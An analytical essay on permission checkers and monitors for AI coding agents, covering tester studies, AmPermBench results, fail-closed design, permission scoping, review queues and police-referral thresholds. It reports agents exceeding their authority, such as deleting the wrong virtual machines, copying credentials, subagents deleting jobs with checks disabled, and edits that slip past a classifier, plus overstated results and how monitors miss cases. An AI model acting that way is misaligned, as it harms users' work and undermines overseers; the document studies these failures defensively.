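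For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends fixed rules that Claude Code applies before consulting the classifier. These rules don't depend on a model's judgement. But they match the text of a command, and the agent can often write the same command in another form. A boundary the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", covers different forms of a command because the classifier interprets it. But the boundary can be lost in a long session if the software shortens the conversation and drops the message.

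### The classifier against 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode.

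The published totals imply these results:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. That falls far short of Sorkin and Woods's hope that a person and an alarm would each catch some of what the other missed.

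Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the approval fatigue that programmers describe. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Many testers may have already had a habit of clicking "yes", or may not have read the prompts.

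The setting may have encouraged that. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and could reasonably assume that nothing they approved would do real damage. Developers have more reason to read the prompts when their own project is at stake, so the 13.6% is probably too low for careful developers working on important systems, though it may be about right for those who approve by default.

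More seriously, Anthropic reports no false-block rate from this comparison. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate from March suggests that auto mode rarely blocked safe commands, but that figure comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic employees' work. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product, so an outside replication would be useful. However, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that fairly serious flaws could shrink it without reversing it.

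Another experiment shows people can do much better under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these while allowing 94% of the actions the task required.

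Several differences could account for the participants' better results. They answered only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to look for them. The results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because buying a lounge pass isn't dangerous and some people might welcome it.

Yan's study also suggests that fewer prompts don't always lead to more careful answers. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet when asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already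 dealt with the risk. Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting records from a live database. It also rated how clearly the user had asked for the action.

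Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

Unlike the testers, these users were doing work they could lose. But they also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production systems and checks each command by hand. If many users do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if people review commands well. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were more likely to be flagged for trivial reasons, the share of them with serious harm would look smaller.

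Neither comparison measures the total harm from agents, which depends on how much they do as well as how well the check works. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, and developers leave it running overnight. Based on the tester study's figures, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions for auto mode to let through as many as people did. Longer runs probably don't increase attempts that much, but they make it less likely that anyone is watching when the classifier misses something.

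In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was clearly better for users who had turned all checks off, but arguably worse for those who carefully reviewed every action. It has since made auto mode the default for both groups. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

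## Independent tests of permission checkers in coding agents

Based on its own employees' work, Anthropic reports that auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Outside researchers have tested permission checkers on harder tasks and found far more errors of both kinds.

Most of their evidence comes from AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In each one, a user asks a coding agent to cancel jobs on a shared computing cluster, restart services, or delete stored files or code repository branches. Some requests name the exact job to cancel, while others refer only to "the stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers. Colleagues' jobs have very similar names, so an agent can do harm just by guessing wrong. An answer key lists what the agent may change in each case.

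In November 2026, Yang and colleagues reported running these requests through Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. All three use a separate AI model to approve or block the agent's riskier actions. The researchers ran each task in a fresh, isolated environment and recorded every action that reached the checker. They labelled an action authorised if the answer key permitted changes to everything the action named, and out of scope otherwise.

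| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved (misses) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 11 of 24 (46%) | 6 of 84 (7%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Authorised actions blocked (false blocks) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These figures show that the checkers could barely tell authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. Claude Code did a little better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The figures can't be used to rank the checkers, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions.

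A checker that blocked a random third of all actions would miss two thirds of the out-of-scope ones and block a third of the authorised ones, so its two error rates would add up to 100%. The two rates add up to 91% for Claude Code, 103% for Codex and 111% for Qwen Code.

### Rules that nobody had given the checkers

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read during the task, as in the earlier example of the colleague's stale files.

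Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but that isn't true of the vaguest requests, which omit the word "my" although the list of permitted jobs stays the same. Even a careful human assistant could not have worked out the rule from such a request, though they might have guessed it or asked.

The miss rates therefore partly measure how well the checkers infer unstated rules. Deleting a colleague's files does the same harm whether or not anyone wrote down a rule against it. But a stricter threshold can't solve the problem, because if two deletions look identical to the checker and only one is authorised, any threshold will block both or neither.

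Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the missing limits to each request. One statement allowed deleting only files in the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to the authentication component. The researchers resubmitted the recorded actions to each product's checker with and without these statements.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
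|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates for the original requests differ from those in the first table because the checkers don't always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The effect of the statements is much larger than this variation. Both types of error also fell in all three products, which moving a threshold can't achieve.

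Ji and colleagues' results show what can happen when a checker becomes stricter without having more information. They compared requests about development systems with requests about live ones, where mistakes do more harm. Auto mode missed 75% of unsafe actions on live systems, compared with 88% on development systems, but it blocked 35% of safe actions, compared with 9%. Under the formula for a gate, a checker should block more readily when a miss is more harmful. But here auto mode blocked 26 percentage points more of the safe actions and caught only 13 points more of the unsafe ones.

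Yang and colleagues had nine AI models judge the recorded actions after giving them the output of the agent's earlier commands and details such as each target's owner. Without stated rules, these extra facts barely changed the average miss rate, which went from 58% to 59%, but they reduced false blocks from 25% to 16%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits. With explicit rules, the same facts cut misses from 9% to 1%.

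Facts mattered most for cancelling jobs, because the command contains only the job's identifier. A checker that knows the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs still can't tell from the identifier who owns the job. Even with the rules stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, but only 4% when they could read the earlier output.

Claude Code's checker leaves out such output to defend against prompt injection. Yang and colleagues did not study hostile text in the checkers' inputs, so their results don't show whether the better decisions would be worth the added risk. The software could perhaps look up the job's owner itself and give the checker only that fact.

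Codex made another kind of error by approving actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. Its checker rates both how well the request authorises an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, and its stated reason was usually that the action was reversible or limited.

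Weighing the possible damage in this way follows the formula for a gate. But a user who has explicitly ruled something out will reasonably expect the checker to enforce that, even if the damage would be small. Codex can also misjudge the damage, especially to someone else's work.

Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the rules stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For Qwen Code it rose only from 21% to 49%, partly because the product denied the agent's attempts to write to its memory files, which left tasks unfinished.

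In practice, whoever writes the rules has no answer key to copy from. Yang and colleagues suggest that a checker could ask the user when the scope is unclear, but they did not measure how often it would have to ask. If it asked about most commands, users would probably stop reading the questions, as they did with Claude Code's original prompts.

### Why Anthropic's error rates are so much lower

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April 2026 and recorded 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (20%). These figures include 93 file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode's classifier never reviews. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier allowed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 38 with permission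 checks turned off.

An agent can avoid a check without trying to. When Claude couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead, and these edits weren't reviewed. Anthropic exempts such edits because of version control, which gives little protection if changing the file immediately changes a running system. But the lists in AmPermBench stood in for real systems, and the missing commands made Claude more likely to edit them, so the test can't show how often such edits do harm in ordinary work.

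Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used very different actions. Most of a coding agent's everyday actions, such as running tests, are plainly harmless, so a low false-block rate is easier to achieve on them. The authorised actions in AmPermBench are deletions, cancellations and restarts, which look much like the unauthorised ones. Yang and colleagues also ran banking and messaging tasks that another benchmark pairs with prompt injections. False-block rates there were lower than on AmPermBench, at about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code.

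The harmful actions also differed. A person had already recognised each of Anthropic's 52 real cases as a mistake, but recognising a harmful action in AmPermBench usually requires a rule nobody has stated.

The damage in everyday use depends heavily on how people phrase their requests. When users named the exact target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed out-of-scope actions for 31% of the vaguest requests, and Codex did so for 75%.

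A low rate of blocks in ordinary work is little evidence that a checker catches the actions it should deny, since a checker that approved everything would block nothing. OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its internal use of Codex shows the checker approving 713 of 720 actions and denying seven. This suggests that the checker rarely interrupts people, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 actions it should have denied.

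### Failing closed when the checker gives no answer

To test whether stronger models make better checkers, Yang and colleagues also sent the recorded requests to a more capable model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24 when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5.

Opus refused all 197 requests to carry out the slower second stage of Claude Code's review. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so everything the fast filter had flagged stayed blocked. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 (10%) to 134 (60%). Counting only misses would have made Opus look like a much better judge.

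In other words, Claude Code failed closed. The usual argument for this is the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which E. Glaser suggested in 1965, according to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Someone mistakenly left off a list of permitted users can't get in and will complain, whereas someone mistakenly left off a list of banned users can get in, possibly without anyone noticing.

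*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested lists of permitted commands and lists of forbidden commands in coding agents whose working environment contained malicious material. Both kinds of list reduced successful attacks. The agents completed slightly less legitimate work with lists of permitted commands and somewhat more with lists of forbidden commands. Neither kind protects completely, because an agent can sometimes achieve a forbidden result through a command that the list allows.

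Saltzer and Schroeder's argument fits the failed Opus test well. If a check blocked 60% of an agent's legitimate actions, the developer would soon look for the cause. If Claude Code had failed open, all 197 actions would have run without the second review, and the session would have looked normal.

But failing closed isn't always less harmful. When the checker gives no verdict, the best estimate of the danger may be the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then by the formula for a gate, blocking an unreviewed action is better only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false block. That ratio is plausible for a command that could erase a customer database, but not for one that runs a test. The case for failing closed is stronger if an attacker could deliberately make the checker fail, because the unreviewed actions would then be more dangerous than average.

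If a check fails closed, an attacker could also stop all work by making it time out repeatedly. Saltzer and Schroeder counted preventing legitimate use as a security violation, alongside stealing or altering information. They also wrote that their principles "do not represent absolute rules".

Designers can make a missing verdict less disruptive. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now often sends an action to Anthropic's servers for review along with the agent's other requests. If the server doesn't offer this review for a session, Claude Code sends the action to a separate classifier instead of blocking it. Claude Code does block the action if the server should have reviewed it but returned no usable verdict.

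Codex distinguishes a timeout from a refusal. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent is told a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer method or ask the user. Otherwise, an agent might mistake a timeout for a refusal and abandon a good plan.

### Granting permissions in advance

A company can also limit an agent's permissions before it starts work. An agent that only has to summarise a report, for instance, doesn't need permission to send email outside the company. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested classifiers that read a task description and decide which of 15 permissions to grant. Granting an unneeded permission is a miss, since a hijacked agent could use it, and withholding a needed one is a false block.

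Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on 500 example tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that received only six examples. The results on 100 further tasks were:

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks without at least one needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Precision, averaged over the 15 permissions | 0.897 | 0.842 |

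Noyan is the paper's only author. A language model generated the tasks for an invented company, so the classifiers' rates on real work could be quite different. None of the tasks was an attack, and the training and test tasks came from the same six departments.

"Precision" means something different in Noyan's paper than it does for most of the checks discussed so far. For those checks, the positive output is a flag or a block, so high precision means that the check is usually right when it stops something, and a designer can often raise precision by blocking less. In Noyan's paper, the positive output is granting a permission, so high precision means that the agent usually needs the permissions it gets, and a designer can often raise it by blocking more.

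An invented example shows the reversal. Two gates each decide on 100 permissions, of which 60 are needed.

| | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed permissions granted | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Unneeded permissions granted | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Precision of grants | 48 of 50 (96%) | 58 of 70 (83%) |
| Precision of denials | 38 of 50 (76%) | 28 of 30 (93%) |

The strict gate has higher precision if a grant counts as positive, while the lenient gate has higher precision if a denial counts as positive. An engineer told only to "favour precision" could therefore build either gate.

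Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a classifier would be good enough to block actions if its precision reached 0.90 and it withheld needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met both conditions at any threshold tried. Raising RoBERTa's threshold to 80% confidence for every permission increased its precision to 0.941, but 27% of tasks then lacked a permission they needed.

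In a hypothetical test, replacing the model's decision about external email with a fixed list of permitted cases raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks lacking a needed permission from 21% to 18%. Noyan argues that the permissions are too broad, because "read the database" covers both harmless and highly sensitive records. No classifier can grant access to only the harmless records until someone splits that permission in two. As in Yang and colleagues' tests, the checker needs better-defined rules more than a different threshold.

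Noyan's preferred classifier depends on whether the system enforces permissions or only observes. When the system enforces them, a task that lacks a permission it needs stops or has to ask for it, so Haiku may be the better choice where completing tasks matters more than the added security risk. When the system only observes, it records the problem for later review and lets the task continue. Noyan prefers RoBERTa in this case because it grants fewer unneeded permissions and its mistakes don't stop any work.

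This is Rule B, which uses a check that triggers more easily for warnings and one that triggers less easily for blocks. But Noyan's comparison leaves out the time spent reviewing the records. With RoBERTa, 21 of the 100 legitimate tasks could have produced a false entry, compared with 11 for Haiku. A company that stores the records and searches them only after an incident can ignore the difference. But an analyst who has to read every entry as it arrives would see false alarms from about twice as many tasks with RoBERTa, and might start to skim them.

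## AI monitors that report to human reviewers

When Noyan's permission system only observes, it leaves its findings for an analyst to read later. AI companies do this on a much larger scale with monitors, which are AI models that read the work of other AI systems, or users' conversations, and pass suspicious cases to people. Most monitors run after the event, so they can't stop the action they report, but they can help a company repair the damage and fix the cause. People can read only a tiny share of the traffic, and that limit changes how much harm a false alarm does.

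### Two hundred reviews a day

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 20 are bad, and its reviewers can read 200 a day. If they chose at random, they would find a bad session about once every 25 days. A monitor that gives every session a suspicion score can help them find far more, but how many depends on how the company uses the scores.

| What reviewers read | Sessions flagged | Bad sessions flagged | Bad sessions reviewed |
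|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random flags, low threshold | about 1,018 | 18 | 3 or 4 |
| Every flag, high threshold | about 112 | 12 | 12 |
| The 200 highest scores | 200 | 14 | 14 |

The low threshold catches 90% of the bad sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones, so reviewers don't read most of the bad sessions it catches because they are mixed in with 1,000 false alarms. The high threshold flags only 0.1% of the harmless sessions, but it leaves 88 reviews unused. With ranking, reviewers use the same scores without a fixed threshold. They start with the most suspicious session and work down until they run out of time.

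A false alarm wastes a few minutes if reviewers have time to spare, but otherwise it pushes the session that would have been 200th off the list. In this example, the last 88 places contain two bad sessions, so each extra false alarm higher up displaces a session with about a 2% chance of being bad. Hiring another reviewer is worthwhile if the next sessions in line are likely enough to be bad, and harmful enough, to justify the time.

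Rules A and B both concern how readily a warning should fire, but here the number of reviewers already determines how many warnings people will read, so a monitor's value depends on how it ranks sessions. A monitor that catches 99% of bad sessions while flagging 5% of harmless ones may still be a poor choice if few of those bad sessions reach the top 200. The cutoff also changes with traffic. If the company ran twice as many sessions, with twice as many bad ones, the same monitor and the same 200 reviews would find fewer than 60% of the bad sessions instead of 70%.

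Reviewers should check a session with a 2% chance that the agent is leaking customer data before one with a 50% chance that it has exaggerated its test results, because a leak would do more harm. If all reviews take equally long, reviewers prevent the most harm when they rank sessions by the probability that each is bad, multiplied by the harm a review would avert. The monitor therefore has to estimate how harmful a session could be as well as how likely it is to be bad.

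### How OpenAI grades its coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes a monitor that judges whether an agent's behaviour is misaligned, meaning that it departs from what the user intended, and gives it a severity from 0 to 4. The monitor relies on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

Most of the misaligned behaviour is low severity, such as overstating how well a task went. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off a monitoring system. Level 4 is for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan, and only artificial tests of the monitor have triggered it.

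In one case from internal use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them, and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that the user might have lost unsaved work. In another case, the agent searched hidden files for login credentials and copied the credentials to another machine to keep a job running. Both cases resemble the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tests.

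The scale ranks cases by intent as well as damage. An agent that destroys a database by mistake would stay at level 3, while a less destructive step in a deliberate plan would reach level 4. This makes sense for a monitor that runs afterwards, when the damage is already done. Its review is useful mainly for what it reveals about future sessions, and a plan is a stronger sign of further trouble than a mistake.

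OpenAI also uses the monitor to compare models before release. It takes the beginnings of real internal sessions, lets two models continue each one on a simulated computer, and grades what they do. GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use showed a similar increase. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

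OpenAI reports that in a later simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Flag counts include false alarms and omit whatever the monitor missed, but the comparison is still informative if the monitor is equally good at judging both models. That assumption is becoming less safe because models' visible reasoning is a less reliable signal than it was, according to a December 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute.

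OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to everything Astra does with tools for outside customers. If people review the worst cases, the number of reviewers has to grow with the traffic, or they will see a smaller share of it.

A different design avoids the shared queue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. The monitor follows the whole session, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even if each step looks fine. It can pause the work and alert the user, who resumes it if the alarm was false.

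Here each user reviews the alerts from their own sessions, so the capacity for review grows with use. The user also knows better than a central reviewer what the agent was supposed to do. But users who see too many false alarms may resume without looking, which is also the problem with Claude Code's permission prompts. OpenAI called the first version "deliberately conservative" and has been tuning it to interrupt people less. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these.

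### Anthropic's fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic published figures for each stage of its internal monitoring in its April 2026 alignment risk update. One monitor reads the agents' reasoning and output, and another also reads the instructions they received. Each flags about 1% of what it reads. A second automated stage discards 95% of the second monitor's flags, and a summarising tool picks out the most worrying of the rest. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week, each the record of an agent's work on a task.

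The second monitor flags about 1,000 of every 100,000 exchanges it reads, and about 50 of those remain after the next filter. When Anthropic began letting the monitor reason before deciding, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, and its detection rate on artificial dangerous transcripts rose from 92% to 100%. If people had been reading the flags directly, the extra flags could have taken up so much of their time that they missed more dangerous exchanges than the monitor newly caught.

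The weak point is the second stage, which filters the monitor's flags before they reach human reviewers. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, so a lower threshold for the first stage would have made no difference. Anthropic thinks the second stage dropped them because it concentrates on behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. That stage may have worked as designed, but Anthropic says it would like to see such cases too.

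In a test, the second stage surfaced four of the five transcripts of staged misbehaviour that Anthropic had added to a day's traffic. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and Anthropic regularly changes the filters without measuring how many bad cases the new version drops. The pipeline has still been useful. It surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's internal use, as well as instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

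Human reviewers can wrongly dismiss a monitor's correct warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that look for faults in training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Some environments, for example, accidentally reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and each flag needed a human decision. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

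This looks like the loss of compliance that false alarms caused in the cockpit experiments, although a growing backlog could also have led reviewers to decide too quickly. Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them. It is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to improve their precision. It probably needs to do both, because reviewers will have to do more work to dismiss each false flag.

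### Sessions that no monitor reads

Ranking can't help with sessions the monitor never scores. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

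Monitoring coverage varies widely. According to ai.rud.is, the monitor that reads both instructions and output checks a 25% sample of the consequential actions from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Anthropic argues that partial coverage still protects well against many dangers, because a model inclined to do something seriously harmful would probably do it more than once.

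Suppose a monitor samples a quarter of all sessions and detects 90% of the bad ones it reads, so its chance of catching any one bad session is 22.5%. If the same fault appears in ten independent sessions, the chance of catching at least one is 92% (1 − 0.775¹⁰). At a sampling rate of 0.2%, that chance falls below 2%. A monitor that looks for recurring faults can therefore be useful with a miss rate that would be unacceptable in a blocking check, if it samples enough traffic and no single failure is a disaster.

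After an incident, a company can also search its old records much more thoroughly than it does day to day. Anthropic did this in 2026 after discovering that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

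Another search followed a fault that had left contractors' conversations without bioweapon classifiers for 11 months. The fault also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 read the contractors' side of every conversation and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people Anthropic had asked to test its defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

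Knowing who had written the transcripts ruled out 95% of the flags, leaving few enough for people to read them all. But a review up to a year later can't take back dangerous information. For its riskiest tests, Anthropic has therefore added a live classifier that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task, and then alerts a person. A false alarm wastes one test run.

### When a reviewer can call the police

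OpenAI monitors ChatGPT conversations for signs of serious violence. Reviewers can ban a user or refer the case to the police, and the two measures have different thresholds.

On 10 February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The news site BetaKit reports that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers found that it broke the company's rules, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral.

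*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm that sues technology companies, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI contacted the police only after eight people had died.

The case reached the top of the review queue, where people disagreed about how much evidence a referral required, so neither the monitor nor a shortage of reviewers caused this miss. The killer also got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered later.

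By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had relaxed its criteria. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, because someone may be about to commit violence without describing it to a chatbot. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary dated this work to several months before the letter, so it seems to have begun before the shooting. After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised to keep strengthening the criteria, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

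O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. That is a weak test of the new rules, because almost any loosening prompted by cases like this one would lead OpenAI to refer this account. To judge the change, we would also need to know how many other people OpenAI now refers and how many of them are dangerous.

A referral is a warning to the police, who can decide to do nothing about it, but it works more like a block for the user. The user can't read the flag and dispute it, and may first learn of it when officers knock on the door. An apology afterwards doesn't undo a search, an injury or a rumour among the neighbours. A designer who classed referrals as warnings and followed Rule B would let the monitor send them freely, although a referral is a much more serious intervention than a comment in a code review.

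The formula for a gate applies here with one change. A referral prevents an attack only if the police act on it successfully, so we must multiply the harm from a miss by the chance of that happening. Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless police visit, and a referral would prevent one attack in ten. OpenAI should then refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack. Requiring credible and imminent planning almost certainly demands much stronger evidence than that.

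This is a strong argument for a lower threshold, but only if a needless visit does little harm. If an attack is only 100 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold rises to about 9%. A visit can go wrong, for instance if the user is in a mental health crisis and the officers expect a gunman. People who write fiction about violence, or who describe violent thoughts in order to get help, would have reason to fear a visit.

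The harm also extends beyond the people the police visit. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and O'Leary's letter acknowledges that OpenAI has to protect their privacy too. If users expect the company to report them, some who are close to violence may stop writing about it, and then the monitor can't flag them and the model can't try to calm them down. Police time is also limited, so a large number of weak referrals from a chatbot company could keep officers from responding to stronger reports, such as a call from a relative who has seen the person's gun.

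I expect these downsides to grow steeply with the number of referrals, which is a reason to loosen the criteria gradually and check the results. A company could also add reviewers with relevant training, as OpenAI has done, or look for more information before deciding. The reviewers might have learned more from finding the second account in 2025 than from any change to the threshold.

The law currently leaves companies largely free to decide whether to report a user. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that Canadian and US law permit a company to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but don't require it. When the police request a user's data, OpenAI will hand it over without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). A legal duty to report could make reporting more consistent, but if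 it punished only failures to report, companies would have a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases and leave the police to assess them.

### Alerts to parents

In 2025 OpenAI said that it would notify parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress. Alerting a parent is a middle option between doing nothing and calling the police. The parent usually knows the teenager far better than a reviewer does, and can often find out by talking to them whether the alarm was real. A low threshold for alerts is easy to defend if the danger is suicide and a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation.

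The same alert can do much more harm in another family if a parent's violence is causing the teenager's distress, or if the teenager has told the chatbot something the parent would punish. The monitor has the conversation but may have little information about the home, so two cases with the same score can require opposite decisions. A reviewer who reads the conversation before the alert goes out can catch some of these cases, which is a better reason for human review than hoping to remove every false alarm. If the parent seems to be the danger, the reviewer needs someone else to contact.

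## Choosing the error direction: the cases compared and a worked calculation

A monitor can flag two teenagers with equal confidence, yet alerting the parents may help one and endanger the other. For safety checks in general, the right confidence threshold depends on what happens after the check fires, which varies widely across the eight cases.

| Case | When the check fires | When it stays silent | Who bears a miss | Who bears a false alarm | Can someone correct a false alarm? | Errs towards |
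|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel verifier | The kernel refuses the program | The program runs with no further check | Machine's owner: a crash or takeover | Author: hours of rewriting | Yes, by rewriting the program | Firing |
| Google's code checkers | A comment appears or the build fails | Tests and reviewers may still find the bug | Engineers and users: a bug to repair later | Engineers: lost time and lost faith in the tool | Comments easily, build errors less so | Silence |
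| Hospital drug alerts | The prescriber sees a warning or can't place the order | The order goes through | Patient: a harmful drug reaction | Prescriber: seconds; after a refusal, patient: days without a drug | Yes, but after a refusal someone must remember to call | Firing |
| Cockpit traffic alerts | The pilot sees or hears an alert | The pilot concentrates on flying | Everyone aboard: a collision | Pilot: a look at the display | Yes, by looking | Firing, in the version that tested best |
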